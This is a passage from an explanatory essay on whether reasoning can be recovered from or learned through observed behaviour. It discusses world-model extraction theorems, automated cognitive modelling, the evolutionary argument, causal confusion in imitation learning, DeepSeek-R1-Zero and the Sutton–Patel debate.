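In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose a robot can press a button that starts a motor with probability 0.7, and can always reset the motor and press again. The observer gives it a goal that it can meet either by turning left and then having the motor start at most $k$ times in ten presses, or by turning right and then having it start more than $k$ times. The robot has no influence over the motor, so the best it can do is bet on the likelier alternative, and its first turn shows which one it has chosen.

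| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ starts | Chance of more than $k$ starts | Optimal first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

An optimal robot switches from right to left at $k = 7$, the median number of starts. It would switch there only if the probability of a start were between about 0.65 and 0.74. Dividing 7 by the 10 presses gives an estimate of 0.7. The goal has depth 21 because each press adds two sub-goals, one for pressing the button and one for the result, and the opening turn adds one more. At this depth, with $\delta = 0$, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.145.

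The robot doesn't have to be perfect. If it turned right at $k = 7$, it would succeed 38 per cent of the time instead of 62, a drop of more than a third. A robot with a failure rate of 0.3 therefore cannot make that mistake, nor can it turn left at $k = 6$, which would reduce its success even more. It has to switch at 7, like the optimal robot.

The observer needs only the first turn each time, so nobody has to press the button or watch the motor. Everything the observer learns about the motor comes from the robot's policy. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome recovers the whole world model.

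The observer is intervening here, by choosing the goals and varying $k$ until the robot's choice changes. A passive record of the same robot could be much less informative. If its owner only set the goal with $k = 0$, the robot would turn right every time, but so would an optimal robot with any motor that starts more than about 7 per cent of the time. A longer record of the same kind would not narrow that range. The record might also show how often the motor started, but that would be evidence about the motor, not about what the robot's policy contains.

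The procedure can miss rare events. If the motor started only once in a hundred presses, ten presses would most likely produce no starts, so an optimal robot would turn left at $k = 0$, as it would if the motor never started. The observer would have to ask about at least 69 presses to tell the two cases apart. Richens and colleagues conclude more generally that agents with short goals or high failure rates need to learn only the more common transitions.

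### Agents with only immediate goals

The theorem gives no useful bound at depth 1, where an agent cares only about the state that follows its next action. Richens and colleagues prove separately that no method could derive one from the agent's policy, because even an optimal policy places no limits on the transition probabilities.

To see why, suppose that an agent has two levers and one step in which to turn on a green light, and it pulls the left lever. That choice is optimal if the left lever works 90 per cent of the time and the right one 20 per cent, but it is also optimal if both work 90 per cent of the time or both work 5 per cent of the time. The observer learns that the left lever is at least as good as the right one, but the probability for either lever could still be anything from 0 to 1. The subtraction problems in the notebook are also one-step tasks, so the theorem does not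 help the notebook's reader.

### A test of the procedure

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents at each amount of random exploration, from 500 to 10,000 steps, then inferred the transition probabilities from the agents' choices between goals. With goals of depth 10, the average error was 0.171 for the least trained agents and 0.066 for the most trained. With goals of depth 600, the errors were 0.155 and 0.031. Deeper goals reduced the error only slightly for the least trained agents, presumably because those agents had little accurate information to extract.

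The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the estimates were still good on average. This is encouraging because real agents' competence is likely to be patchy. However, these agents were built to learn an explicit model and plan with it, although the extraction procedure had no access to that model. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can find an existing model, but the claim that agents built without one must acquire one depends on the proof.

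### Agents that act at random or cannot see

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the assumptions that the agent is deterministic and that it sees the state of its environment.

For agents that act partly at random, the failure rate has to be below one half. A robot that tossed a coin to choose its first turn would win half of its bets whatever the value of $k$, and so would always reach at least half of the best possible success rate. An agent with a failure rate of one half may therefore know nothing about the motor. Below one half, the agent must favour the likelier alternative once the gap between them is wide enough, and the observer looks for the value of $k$ at which its preference changes. An observer who sees only single moves would have to set the same goal repeatedly to find out how often the agent turns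 each way.

With $m$ tries, the bound on the error becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{m}L} + \frac{2L}{3m} + \frac{1}{m}, \qquad L = \log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

For the motor and ten presses, with $\delta = 0$, this guarantees an error of at most 0.32, compared with 0.145 for a deterministic agent. With a thousand presses the bounds are 0.019 and 0.014, so randomness raises the bound only slightly when the goals are long.

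The result seems too strong for agents that cannot see, because it implies that a robot's policy must contain the motor's probability even if every state looks the same to the robot. Cifuentes explains that this is because the goals in the proof require only one intelligent decision, the opening turn. After that, the robot can move at random, since it will eventually reach the button as often as it needs to and the goals set no deadline. The goals also refer to the true states of the environment, so the robot can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If they referred only to what the robot observes, a robot to which everything looked the same could be optimal without any information about the motor. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. The extension to partial observation is therefore less general than the paper's title suggests.

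Cifuentes also shows that the observer can use much simpler goals. "At most 7 starts in ten presses" covers 968 different orders of success and failure, which the agent has to handle as a single goal. The observer can instead offer a choice between two outcomes, such as "the first three presses all start the motor" and "the first press fails". An optimal robot would bet on three successes in a row (0.343) over one failure (0.3), but on one failure over four successes in a row (0.240). From those two choices, the observer can conclude that the probability of a press starting the motor is between 0.68 and 0.72, a narrower range than the ten-press goals gave.

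### Why a world model is not yet a reasoning process

An agent could reason with a world model, but the model does not determine how the agent chooses an action. Suppose a repair takes three steps, each of which works with probability 0.7, and a search for an engineer succeeds half of the time. One robot multiplies the three probabilities, gets 0.343 and looks for the engineer. Another imagines a hundred repairs, counts about 34 successes and also looks for the engineer. A third finds the right move in a table that a programmer worked out in advance. If the three robots respond the same way to every goal, the observer will extract the same world model from all of them, although the third robot does no planning.

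Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem, which proves that the policy encodes a world model, does not show what the agent uses the model for.

The theorem also recovers the environment's actual probabilities, within the error bound, and these may differ from what the agent believes. In a variant the paper offers, the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model of the world, and the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes. But this variant assumes from the start that the agent has such a model.

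Both versions depend on knowing what the agent is trying to do. The observer here uses the known goal to try to infer the environment, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knew the environment and tried to infer the agent's reward. If the robot were trying to fail, it would turn left at $k = 0$, and the observer would conclude that the motor never starts. The competence assumption rules out such a robot, but the observer can't verify that assumption from the robot's choices without some independent knowledge of the motor.

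### Programs that predict choices

Cognitive scientists try to identify the process behind behaviour by writing candidate processes as programs. Each program takes what a subject has experienced so far and returns a probability for each possible next choice. The scientists then compare the programs by how well they predict the subjects' choices.

In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such programs with a system called DataDIVER. In its first stage, a language model proposes edits to a population of programs, and an evolutionary algorithm favours the ones that predict best. The second stage looks for simpler programs that still predict above a set standard. The system measures simplicity with a formula that uses a program's operations and variables to estimate how much effort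 a programmer would need to understand it.

The researchers ran this search on five existing datasets in which subjects repeatedly chose between options and received rewards. They developed the programs on half of the subjects in each dataset and tested them on the other half. They scored each program by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the choices subjects made. The table shows how much the best-predicting programs improved on the best model that experts had written by hand.

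| Subjects | Options | Gain over the handwritten model (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| People | four keys, each paying between 1 and 100 points | 5.8 |
| Rats | two ports to poke with the nose | 0.50 |
| Fruit flies | two odours in a Y-shaped maze | 0.51 |
| Monkeys | three images, with a new one sometimes replacing an old one | 0.47 |
| Rats, in a two-step task | two options, each leading by chance to one of two intermediate outcomes | 1.4 |

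Recurrent neural networks trained on the same datasets predicted choices about as well as the programs, with an average difference of 0.05 percentage points. The networks did better on the human data and worse on three of the animal datasets. Since a program with named variables and a network of artificial neurons can predict the same choices almost equally well, a good fit does not show that a subject works like either of them.

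The best-predicting programs were very hard to read, with about 13 times the estimated effort of the handwritten models. The simplest ones needed 59 per cent of that effort, and most of them still predicted better than the handwritten models. These simpler programs are more useful as hypotheses because a scientist can work out what they imply.

One hypothesis concerns how people remember rewards. In the standard account, each reward moves the stored value of the chosen option part of the way towards that reward. The programs discovered for the human data instead replaced the chosen option's value with the latest reward, and let the values of the other options drift towards the recent average reward.

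The two accounts can make opposite predictions. Suppose one person presses the same key four times and gets 80, 80, 80 and 20 points, while another gets 20 every time. Under a standard rule that moves the key's value 30 per cent of the way towards each new reward, the first person's key ends up worth about 62 and the second person's 20, so the first person should be more inclined to press it again. Under the discovered rule, both keys are worth 20, but the high rewards have raised the values of the first person's other keys, so the first person should be more inclined to switch.

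Kasenberg and colleagues found the second pattern when they re-examined the human data. The latest reward made people more likely to repeat a choice, while rewards from two to ten trials earlier made them more likely to switch. Two of the programs also predicted that a single different choice can erase the habit formed by a long run of identical choices. In the data, people were more likely to return to a choice as the run grew to about five, and less likely after longer runs. Choices simulated with the handwritten model showed neither pattern.

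These findings offer more evidence than a good overall score, because the researchers derived a specific prediction from each program and then tested it. But they tested the predictions on behaviour from the same dataset the programs came from, and no one compared the programs' variables with brain activity. The programs for the monkeys kept an image's novelty separate from its expected reward. This suggests that recordings might show separate neural signals for the two, but the researchers leave that to future work. They warn that there is "no guarantee" that their models match the brain's mechanisms, and recommend treating the models as candidate hypotheses.

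### Choosing a task that separates planning from habit

DataDIVER learned only from existing trials, but the original experimenters had chosen the tasks, and a well-chosen task can reveal more about reasoning than many ordinary choices. In the two-step task, for example, each option usually leads to one intermediate outcome and occasionally to the other, and the intermediate outcome determines the chance of a reward.

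Suppose a rat goes left but, by an unlikely transition, ends up where going right usually leads, and gets a reward there. It should go left again if it simply repeats rewarded choices, but right if it uses its knowledge of the transitions, because going right is the more reliable way to reach the place where it got the reward. If each choice always led to its own outcome, a record of choices and rewards would not separate these two strategies.

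The programs that DataDIVER found for this dataset typically contained both strategies. The researchers could usually remove the one that repeats rewarded choices with little or no loss of accuracy. This suggests that the rats were using something like a world model to choose, which is more than the general-agents theorem could show. The result doesn't reveal how the rats made the calculation.

### One model for many experiments

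A model that predicts choices in one task might fail in another. In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) tested how well a few established principles of memory and learning could explain behaviour across 137 psychology experiments. They built these principles into a single model, CORE, and fitted it to 7,036,442 choices from 80,452 experimental sessions.

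CORE reads a transcript of each session, including the instructions, the stimuli, the feedback and the participant's earlier responses. After converting the text into speech sounds, it passes them through six layers of memory and predicts the next button press. Each memory is a matrix $H_t$, which changes at every step according to

$$H_t = H_{t-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha_t) + \mathrm{diag}(\beta_t)\,v_t k_t^{\top}$$

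The first term keeps some of the old memory, in proportions set by $\alpha_t$. The second stores new content, $v_t$, with a strength set by $\beta_t$ and under a label, $k_t$, that helps the model retrieve it later. The new content is a prediction error, the difference between the current input and what the memory predicted for that label, so CORE stores only what it had not already predicted. Because CORE computes $\alpha_t$, $\beta_t$ and $k_t$ from the current input, what it remembers depends on the context.

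The researchers tested CORE on 597,873 choices from sessions left out of the training data. Calculated from their totals, the geometric mean probability that CORE gave to participants' actual choices was about 0.64. It was about 0.58 for a transformer of similar size and about 0.52 for Centaur, a much larger language model fine-tuned on human behaviour. CORE predicted choices better than the transformer in all 62 source studies, and better than Centaur in 47.

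Binz and Schulz also used CORE to simulate participants, and the simulated data reproduced 50 of 67 effects reported in the original studies. CORE did best on exploration and on learning from reward, and worst on language and social judgement, where people draw on knowledge from outside the laboratory. It has no explicit planning mechanism, but it reproduced four of the six effects that the researchers classed as planning. It missed the signature of planning in one of the two-step experiments. A model can therefore reproduce effects from planning tasks without having been designed to plan.

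The checks did include CORE's internal variables. In the part of one layer where the trend was strongest, the learning rate fell as a game went on in 15 of 17 experiments, as theories of Bayesian learning predict. In another part, chosen in the same way, memories faded much faster at the boundary between two games, which fits the theory that people reset their picture of a situation when a new one begins. Most of the rest of the layer showed the same two trends on average. But these comparisons are with theories of the mind. Binz and Schulz did not compare CORE with brain recordings, and they say that its principles are interpretable but its computations are not.

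### Using mistakes to find a mechanism

Mistakes, like the notebook's 312, can reveal more about an agent's method than correct answers do. *Setting Up for Failure* (Radmard, Bays and Lengyel, 2025) applied this idea to visual memory and compared the resulting models with brain recordings.

In one task, a subject sees two coloured items in different places. The items disappear, and after a short delay a cue indicates one of the places and the subject has to report the colour that was there. People sometimes report the other item's colour instead, which psychologists call a swap error, and they do so more often when the two items were close together.

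Researchers usually train a neural network to do such a task as well as possible. Radmard and colleagues trained a network this way, and it made no swap errors, even when they added noise to its activity or put the items closer together than in training. They therefore trained other networks to reproduce the whole distribution of responses, including mistakes. An earlier method, published by Ji-An and colleagues in 2025, also fitted networks directly to behaviour, but Radmard and colleagues say that it works only for choices from a fixed set of options, whereas a colour report can fall anywhere on a continuous circle.

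The researchers trained the networks on artificial responses, because experiments produce too few real ones. They generated these responses with a statistical model of swap errors, which they adjusted by hand to show the typical pattern. Of the three versions of the training data, one had no swap errors, one had swap errors that were equally likely at any distance between items, and one had more swap errors when the items were close together, as in real experiments.

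Only the networks that learned from the third version developed internal activity resembling recordings from macaques, and the resemblance held even in trials without a swap error. So training on a more realistic pattern of mistakes produced a more realistic mechanism, even without brain data. This is the only one of these cognitive studies that checked its models against something other than behaviour or psychological theory.

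The match with the macaque recordings was only qualitative, and it concerned features that other researchers had already reported. The training data also reflected what Radmard and colleagues already knew about swap errors, and they had chosen a network design that resembles the cortex. The study therefore supports using the details of mistakes to narrow down the mechanisms that could produce them, but it did not recover a mechanism from any particular subject's responses. The networks also yield new predictions about how swap errors arise, which experimenters could test with further recordings.

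## The argument from evolution

Researchers who fit models to the choices of people and rats try to infer the process behind the behaviour. If the argument from evolution is right, a learner that only needs to be able to think can skip this inference. The argument has five steps.

1. Natural selection acted on organisms through the results of what they did, such as whether they found food, escaped predators or raised young.
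2. It had no record of anyone's thoughts to copy.
3. It still produced creatures that think.
4. So thinking can arise from interaction with an environment, without access to any thoughts.
5. So a learner needs no access to thoughts in order to learn to think.

Step 1 needs a qualification, because selection also acted on the resources and time brains need. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, note that greater intelligence can require more energy or slow an animal's maturing, and that these drawbacks may outweigh the benefits. Two animals that behaved identically could therefore have fared differently if one's brain needed twice as much food. The reader of the notebook has no such indirect access to what happens inside the author's head.

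Step 2 is true of the first creatures that thought. Byrnes illustrates this with an imagined universe in which no intelligent animal has ever used language. Nobody there could learn to think by imitation, yet our ancestors started from that position and invented language and science. People alive today grow up hearing others reason aloud, so their abilities are weaker evidence of what can arise without others' thoughts to copy.

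Step 3 is not in dispute, and step 4 follows if "can" means only that it has happened once.

Step 5 does not follow. Organisms varied and acted, and the variants that fared well left more descendants. A learner that tries things and meets the consequences is in a similar position, but the reader of the notebook is not. The reader sees that the author wrote 312 for 612 − 297, but never what would have happened if the author had written something else. The evolutionary argument therefore supports learners that act, but gives no evidence either way on whether watching is enough.

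The comparison with evolution is loose even for learners that act. Selection shaped brains over many generations, and each brain then learned within its lifetime. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel describes evolution as a form of reinforcement learning that produced another reinforcement learner, one that can also imitate selectively. Placing an arbitrary learning system in an environment reproduces only the learning within a lifetime, and the system may lack whatever evolution built into brains.

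The argument applies to only one of the three aims, acquiring an ability to reason. Evolution did not match the behaviour of any existing agent, and there was no earlier thinker whose reasoning it could have recovered.

### How much luck evolution needed

Some writers use evolution to argue that engineers will soon build machines as intelligent as people. They reason that if a blind process could produce human intelligence, the problem can't be too hard. Shulman and Bostrom object that we would see evidence of evolution's success on our planet however unlikely that success was.

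They compare two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life develop human-level intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, workable designs are so rare that only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life ever develops it. In both scenarios, every civilisation that looks into its own origins finds that evolution produced its ancestors. This is an observation selection effect, meaning that the evidence has been filtered by the conditions needed for anyone to observe it.

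Whether our own existence still counts as evidence depends on an unsettled question in probability. Suppose that God tosses a fair coin, creating ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random sample from everyone who exists. Heads would put everyone in the first ten rooms and tails only one person in a hundred, so the probability of heads is

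$$\frac{1}{1+0.01} = \frac{100}{101}$$

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence also favours hypotheses with more observers. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, which cancels the evidence from the room number and leaves heads and tails equally likely.

Under SSA, our existence is not evidence about how hard it is for thinking to evolve, because all evolved thinkers live on planets where thinking evolved. SIA favours Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of about $10^{1000}$, enough to outweigh any evidence from the fossil record. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that it may seem objectionable to draw such a strong conclusion from almost no observation. SIA also implies that anyone who gives any chance to a world with infinitely many observers like us should become certain of it.

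Someone who rejects SIA can still learn from abilities that evolved more than once, since the selection effect guarantees only one success. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses developed memory and tool use separately from humans. Crows did too, and one named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Evolving tool use from such a simple ancestor therefore probably didn't take extraordinary luck.

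But all these animals inherited a nervous system, which evolved only once and may have been extremely unlikely. No other surviving lineage has reached human-level intelligence, although humans may have prevented that by occupying the niche first. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the record is consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve. They still think the record should raise our confidence in machine intelligence somewhat, because it rules out many particular ways evolving intelligence could have been hard.

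They also warn that an octopus or crow brain may work differently from ours in ways its behaviour does not reveal. If so, selection produced similar abilities through different mechanisms, much as training did in the recurrent networks Turner and colleagues studied.

Step 4 still holds, because one success is enough to show that something is possible. But the selection effect weakens the case that a learner with similar feedback would probably succeed.

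### The cost of repeating the search

Luck aside, Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computing it would take to repeat evolution's search. They count only animals with nervous systems, which are mostly insects. About $10^{19}$ insects with $10^5$ neurons each, the number in a fruit fly, make $10^{24}$ neurons, and they add a factor of ten for other animals. A simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 floating-point operations per second. To run a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would therefore need

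$$10^{25} \times 10^{3} \times 10^{9} = 10^{37}$$

operations per second. Allowing for simpler and more detailed models of neurons, they give a range of $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote managed $10^{16}$. Commodity computers were then becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, and a century at that rate would add about 15 zeros, barely reaching the bottom of the range.

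An engineer could avoid much of evolution's waste. Much of natural selection went into immune systems, for example, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom think avoiding such waste could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they see no good way to narrow that down. However, their estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and a world for them to live in, which evolution did not have to simulate.

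The estimate is for a search that starts from almost nothing. A record of what intelligent creatures have done might make the search far shorter, even if it contains none of their thoughts, but a learner who relies on such a record has to deal with what it leaves out.

### What watching leaves open

Suppose that the notebook's pages have coffee stains, and the stained pages contain more mistakes. Coffee might make the author careless, or tiredness might lead both to coffee and to mistakes. To put invented numbers on the second possibility, let the author be tired on half of all evenings. A tired author drinks coffee 80 per cent of the time and gets 20 per cent of answers wrong. A rested author drinks it 20 per cent of the time and gets 5 per cent wrong. Coffee itself has no effect. The stained pages then have an error rate of

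$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{coffee}) = 0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.17$$

and the clean pages one of 0.08. A visitor who decided by coin toss whether to serve coffee would find something else:

$$P(\text{error} \mid do(\text{coffee})) = 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.125$$

The error rate without coffee would also be 0.125. The symbol $do$ marks a value that somebody set rather than observed. With a longer notebook, the observer could estimate the 0.17 and the 0.08 more precisely, but still would not learn that withholding coffee makes no difference. Passive data can sometimes be enough to answer a causal question if the observer makes further assumptions or has recorded the hidden factor, here tiredness.

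Animals constantly run small experiments of this kind as they move. In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether kittens need such experiments to learn to use their eyes. They raised kittens in the dark, apart from three hours a day in pairs on a lit carousel. One kitten in each pair could walk freely, and a mechanism moved the other in step with it, so both saw much the same things. They then put the kittens on a visual cliff, a platform with an apparent drop on one side. The kittens that had walked distinguished the shallow side from the drop, but the passive ones showed no sign of doing so.

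In 1970, Hein and colleagues tested whether the passive kittens had become reluctant to move in response to what they saw. They let each kitten use one eye while it walked and the other while the apparatus carried it. The same kitten succeeded at the cliff with the first eye and failed with the second, which is hard to explain by general reluctance.

Other researchers had trouble repeating the carousel result. In 1988, Walk and colleagues gave some passive kittens toy cars to watch, racing round a track. These kittens did learn to tell the shallow side from the drop, which suggests that the original passive kittens had failed because they were paying less attention. Results for adults who wear distorting prisms are also mixed. In several experiments by Held and his collaborators, people adapted only when they moved themselves, but in other experiments people adapted without active movement,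 or without any movement at all. So acting helps, partly by giving the animal a reason to pay attention, but nobody has established that it is strictly necessary, and judging depth is very different from reasoning.

### Clones that mistake effects for causes

A system trained by behavioural cloning only observes during training, but it has to act afterwards. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes how this can lead to failure. Suppose a network learns to drive from recordings that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light reliably indicates braking in the recordings, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light never comes on because the network never starts to brake. A second network that cannot see the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead, and it drives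 well.

De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced the same effect by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the clone's input. In the video game Pong, this made the clone better at predicting demonstrations it had not trained on but worse at playing. They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues with a realistic driving game. A clone given the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one that wasn't, but drove little more than half as far and collided about twice as often.

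A clone's score on held-out pages can be misleading. If a driver does the same thing as a moment ago in 95 frames out of 100, a clone that always repeats the last action scores 95 per cent but misses every decision to start or stop. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) write in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* that causally confused agents have a low training loss but perform poorly once their own actions determine what they see next.

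A related error can arise when the clone writes text. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) credits Ortega and colleagues (2021) with showing that a sequence model draws wrong conclusions if it treats its own past actions as observations rather than interventions. Suppose the notebook's author writes "checked" beside an answer only after checking it, and those answers are nearly always right. A clone learns that "checked" is strong evidence of a right answer. When the clone itself writes "checked", it has checked nothing, but it continues as though the author had written the word. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) traces such errors to hidden confounders, factors that influenced the demonstrator but do not appear in the record. The author's private working is one such factor, so imitators of reasoning are especially exposed to the problem.

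Most remedies add information that the plain record lacks. With $n$ features in view, there are $2^n$ possible sets of features that the driver might be responding to. de Haan and colleagues train one network on randomly chosen sets, so that it can act on any of them, and then look for the right set. They either ask the expert what to do in the situations where the network's actions differ most from set to set, or let the network drive with different sets and compare the rewards. Pfrommer and colleagues don't need an expert to answer questions, but they must be able to choose the situation in which each run starts. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where the human demonstrator was looking, which are still passive data but are closer to the demonstrator's reasoning than the actions alone.

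Newer systems still have this problem. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) describes a robot that learns which parts of an image matter. It did better than the standard method, but its success rate fell to 2 per cent when it had to use the whole image. The encoded image has 153,600 dimensions, so checking all $2^n$ sets is infeasible. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot learned two ways of pulling a book from a shelf by imitating demonstrations in which each way tended to occur with a particular background colour. The background then influenced how it pulled. Researchers raised its success rate to 84 per cent by finding the demonstrations responsible for its failures and rebalancing the training data.

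### Learning to experiment by watching experiments

Passive learners have one way around the limits of passive data. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether an agent could learn how to experiment from recordings of someone else's experiments, as a student might from a textbook.

They built small systems of five variables, A to E, in which some variables influence others. The connections change in every episode. An expert program sets each variable in turn and observes the effect on the others. It then receives a goal, such as maximising E, works out which variable to set, and sets it. The learner trains by behavioural cloning on recordings of these episodes, which contain the expert's experiments and final choices but not the planning in between.

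In the training episodes, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test, D was the variable with the most influence on E, and the learner could run its own experiments. It found the connection and got nearly the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's much more closely than they matched simple rules such as repeating whichever action had given the highest value. In a version with ten variables, five of them relevant, it also experimented correctly on combinations of variables it had never seen anyone test.

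This is good evidence that a learner can acquire a reasoning ability from behaviour alone. The data did not include the expert's inferences, but the learner came to make inferences that served the same purpose. The results do not show that it made them in the same way. However, the learner was helped by an unlimited supply of fresh recordings, which showed the expert running informative experiments. A follow-up test confirmed that the learner still had to intervene for itself to find things out.

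### A language model rewarded for right answers

The best-known attempt to train a model to reason from the consequences of its answers is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Developers often start by training a model on worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company skipped this step for R1-Zero and began with large-scale reinforcement learning. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), DeepSeek rewarded the model for reaching correct answers and did not teach it to follow human-selected reasoning examples.

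The method, group relative policy optimization, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. If attempt $i$ out of $G$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 attempts out of 16 are right and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0, the right ones have an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Because the reward depends only on the answer, training equally reinforces any line of working that leads to a right answer. If all 16 attempts are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

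R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during training, and to 86.7 per cent with a majority vote among its own answers. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports these figures, which come from DeepSeek's first account in January 2025. Nature Asia, describing the version published in *Nature* later that year, gives scores on a mathematics benchmark of 77.9 per cent for R1-Zero and 79.8 per cent for R1, a sibling model whose training also included human supervision. In DeepSeek's own comparison in *DeepSeek-R1*, R1 beat the average human competitor on the AIME.

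R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed several languages. When DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly. Rewarding right answers evidently doesn't make a model's reasoning resemble a person's. This is a problem for anyone trying to recover human reasoning, though not for someone who only wants the ability.

Unlike evolution, R1-Zero started from a model that had already learned to predict human text, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter V3. That text would have included proofs, worked solutions and arguments, which are thoughts that people wrote down. R1-Zero therefore shows that a developer can leave demonstrated reasoning out of the last stage of training, but not that a model can do without recorded thoughts altogether.

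### Creating reasoning or selecting it

Researchers disagree about whether training of this kind creates new reasoning or makes existing reasoning more frequent. Much of the dispute concerns a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A hypothetical test has two problems. The base model, before reinforcement learning, solves the first 5 per cent of the time and the second 2 per cent. After training, the model solves the first 60 per cent of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 30 per cent and the base model 3.5 per cent. With a hundred attempts at each, where one success is enough, the base model averages about 93 per cent and the trained model 50 per cent.

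*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites Yue and colleagues, who found in 2025 that base models catch up with their trained counterparts when $k$ is large. It also cites studies in which base models backtracked and checked their work before any reinforcement learning. On this evidence, training mostly selects solutions that the model could already produce, and it makes the model's output less varied.

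Other studies have found that pass@k improves substantially after training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues from theory and experiments that a model can train on sub-tasks it can solve and combine them into lines of reasoning that the base model lacked. Suppose a problem has ten steps. A model that gets each step right half of the time would solve the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. If training raised its success rate on each step to 90 per cent, it would solve the problem 35 per cent of the time. This improvement could be described either as a sharpening of ten old skills or as a new ability, and both descriptions fit the numbers.

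Pass@k is also a poor guide to reasoning when $k$ is very large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has a 63 per cent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in a thousand attempts. A base model that catches up after many attempts may have reasoned its way to some answers and found others by chance.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* compares the rival explanations by intervening on a base model as it works on hard competition problems. According to its subtitle, reinforcement learning adds "a few decisions the base model would not make". The experiment covers one trained model and its base, so other models may differ. But if a few decisions are enough, the base model must already have had most of what it needed, which it had learned from human text.

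### Starting without human text

A learner that started with no human record would be a closer parallel with evolution. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned Go entirely by playing against itself and became stronger than AlphaGo, which had first learned from human games. This shows that superhuman skill does not require a human example to copy. But Go has simple, fixed rules, and a program can easily play millions of games.

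In small experiments, Dasgupta and colleagues, whose work Lampinen and colleagues build on, showed that agents can learn to reason about causes through reinforcement learning across many related tasks, without a built-in procedure for it. There seems to be no comparable result for reasoning as broad as a person's, or even a language model's.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, hopes to supply one. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes Oak Lab, which the two men founded to build agents that learn continually from their own experience rather than from people. They aim to build a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. So far this is a research programme, and it would be much stronger evidence if it succeeded.

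### Sutton and Patel on imitation

Sutton set out his objection to learning from human text in an interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton* (2025). NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) quotes him defining experience as "the data you get when you interact with the world". A language model instead learns what a person did in a given situation. He thinks it has no goal, because predicting the next word changes nothing in the world, and that without a goal there is no right or wrong thing to say. He also denies that it has a world model, arguing that it can predict what a person would say will happen, but not what will happen. The theorem that capable agents contain world models does not refute him, since it applies only to agents that can achieve a wide range of goals.

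Sutton believes that the way animals learn supports his case. Infants wave their arms and move their eyes with no examples to follow, and squirrels learn about the world without schooling. He says that psychology recognises basic processes for prediction and for trial and error but none for imitation. Patel replies with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepts the example but regards such learning as a small addition to what people share with other animals.

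Patel later wrote that he understood Sutton's view better but still thought Sutton distinguished too sharply between imitation and experience. He concedes that matching human text does not make a model right about the world. But he thinks a model that has learned from human text obviously learns more easily from the world afterwards, and this is what matters to him. Models trained with reinforcement learning have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he says they could not have done so from scratch. He compares human data to fossil fuels, a limited resource that still made later technologies possible.

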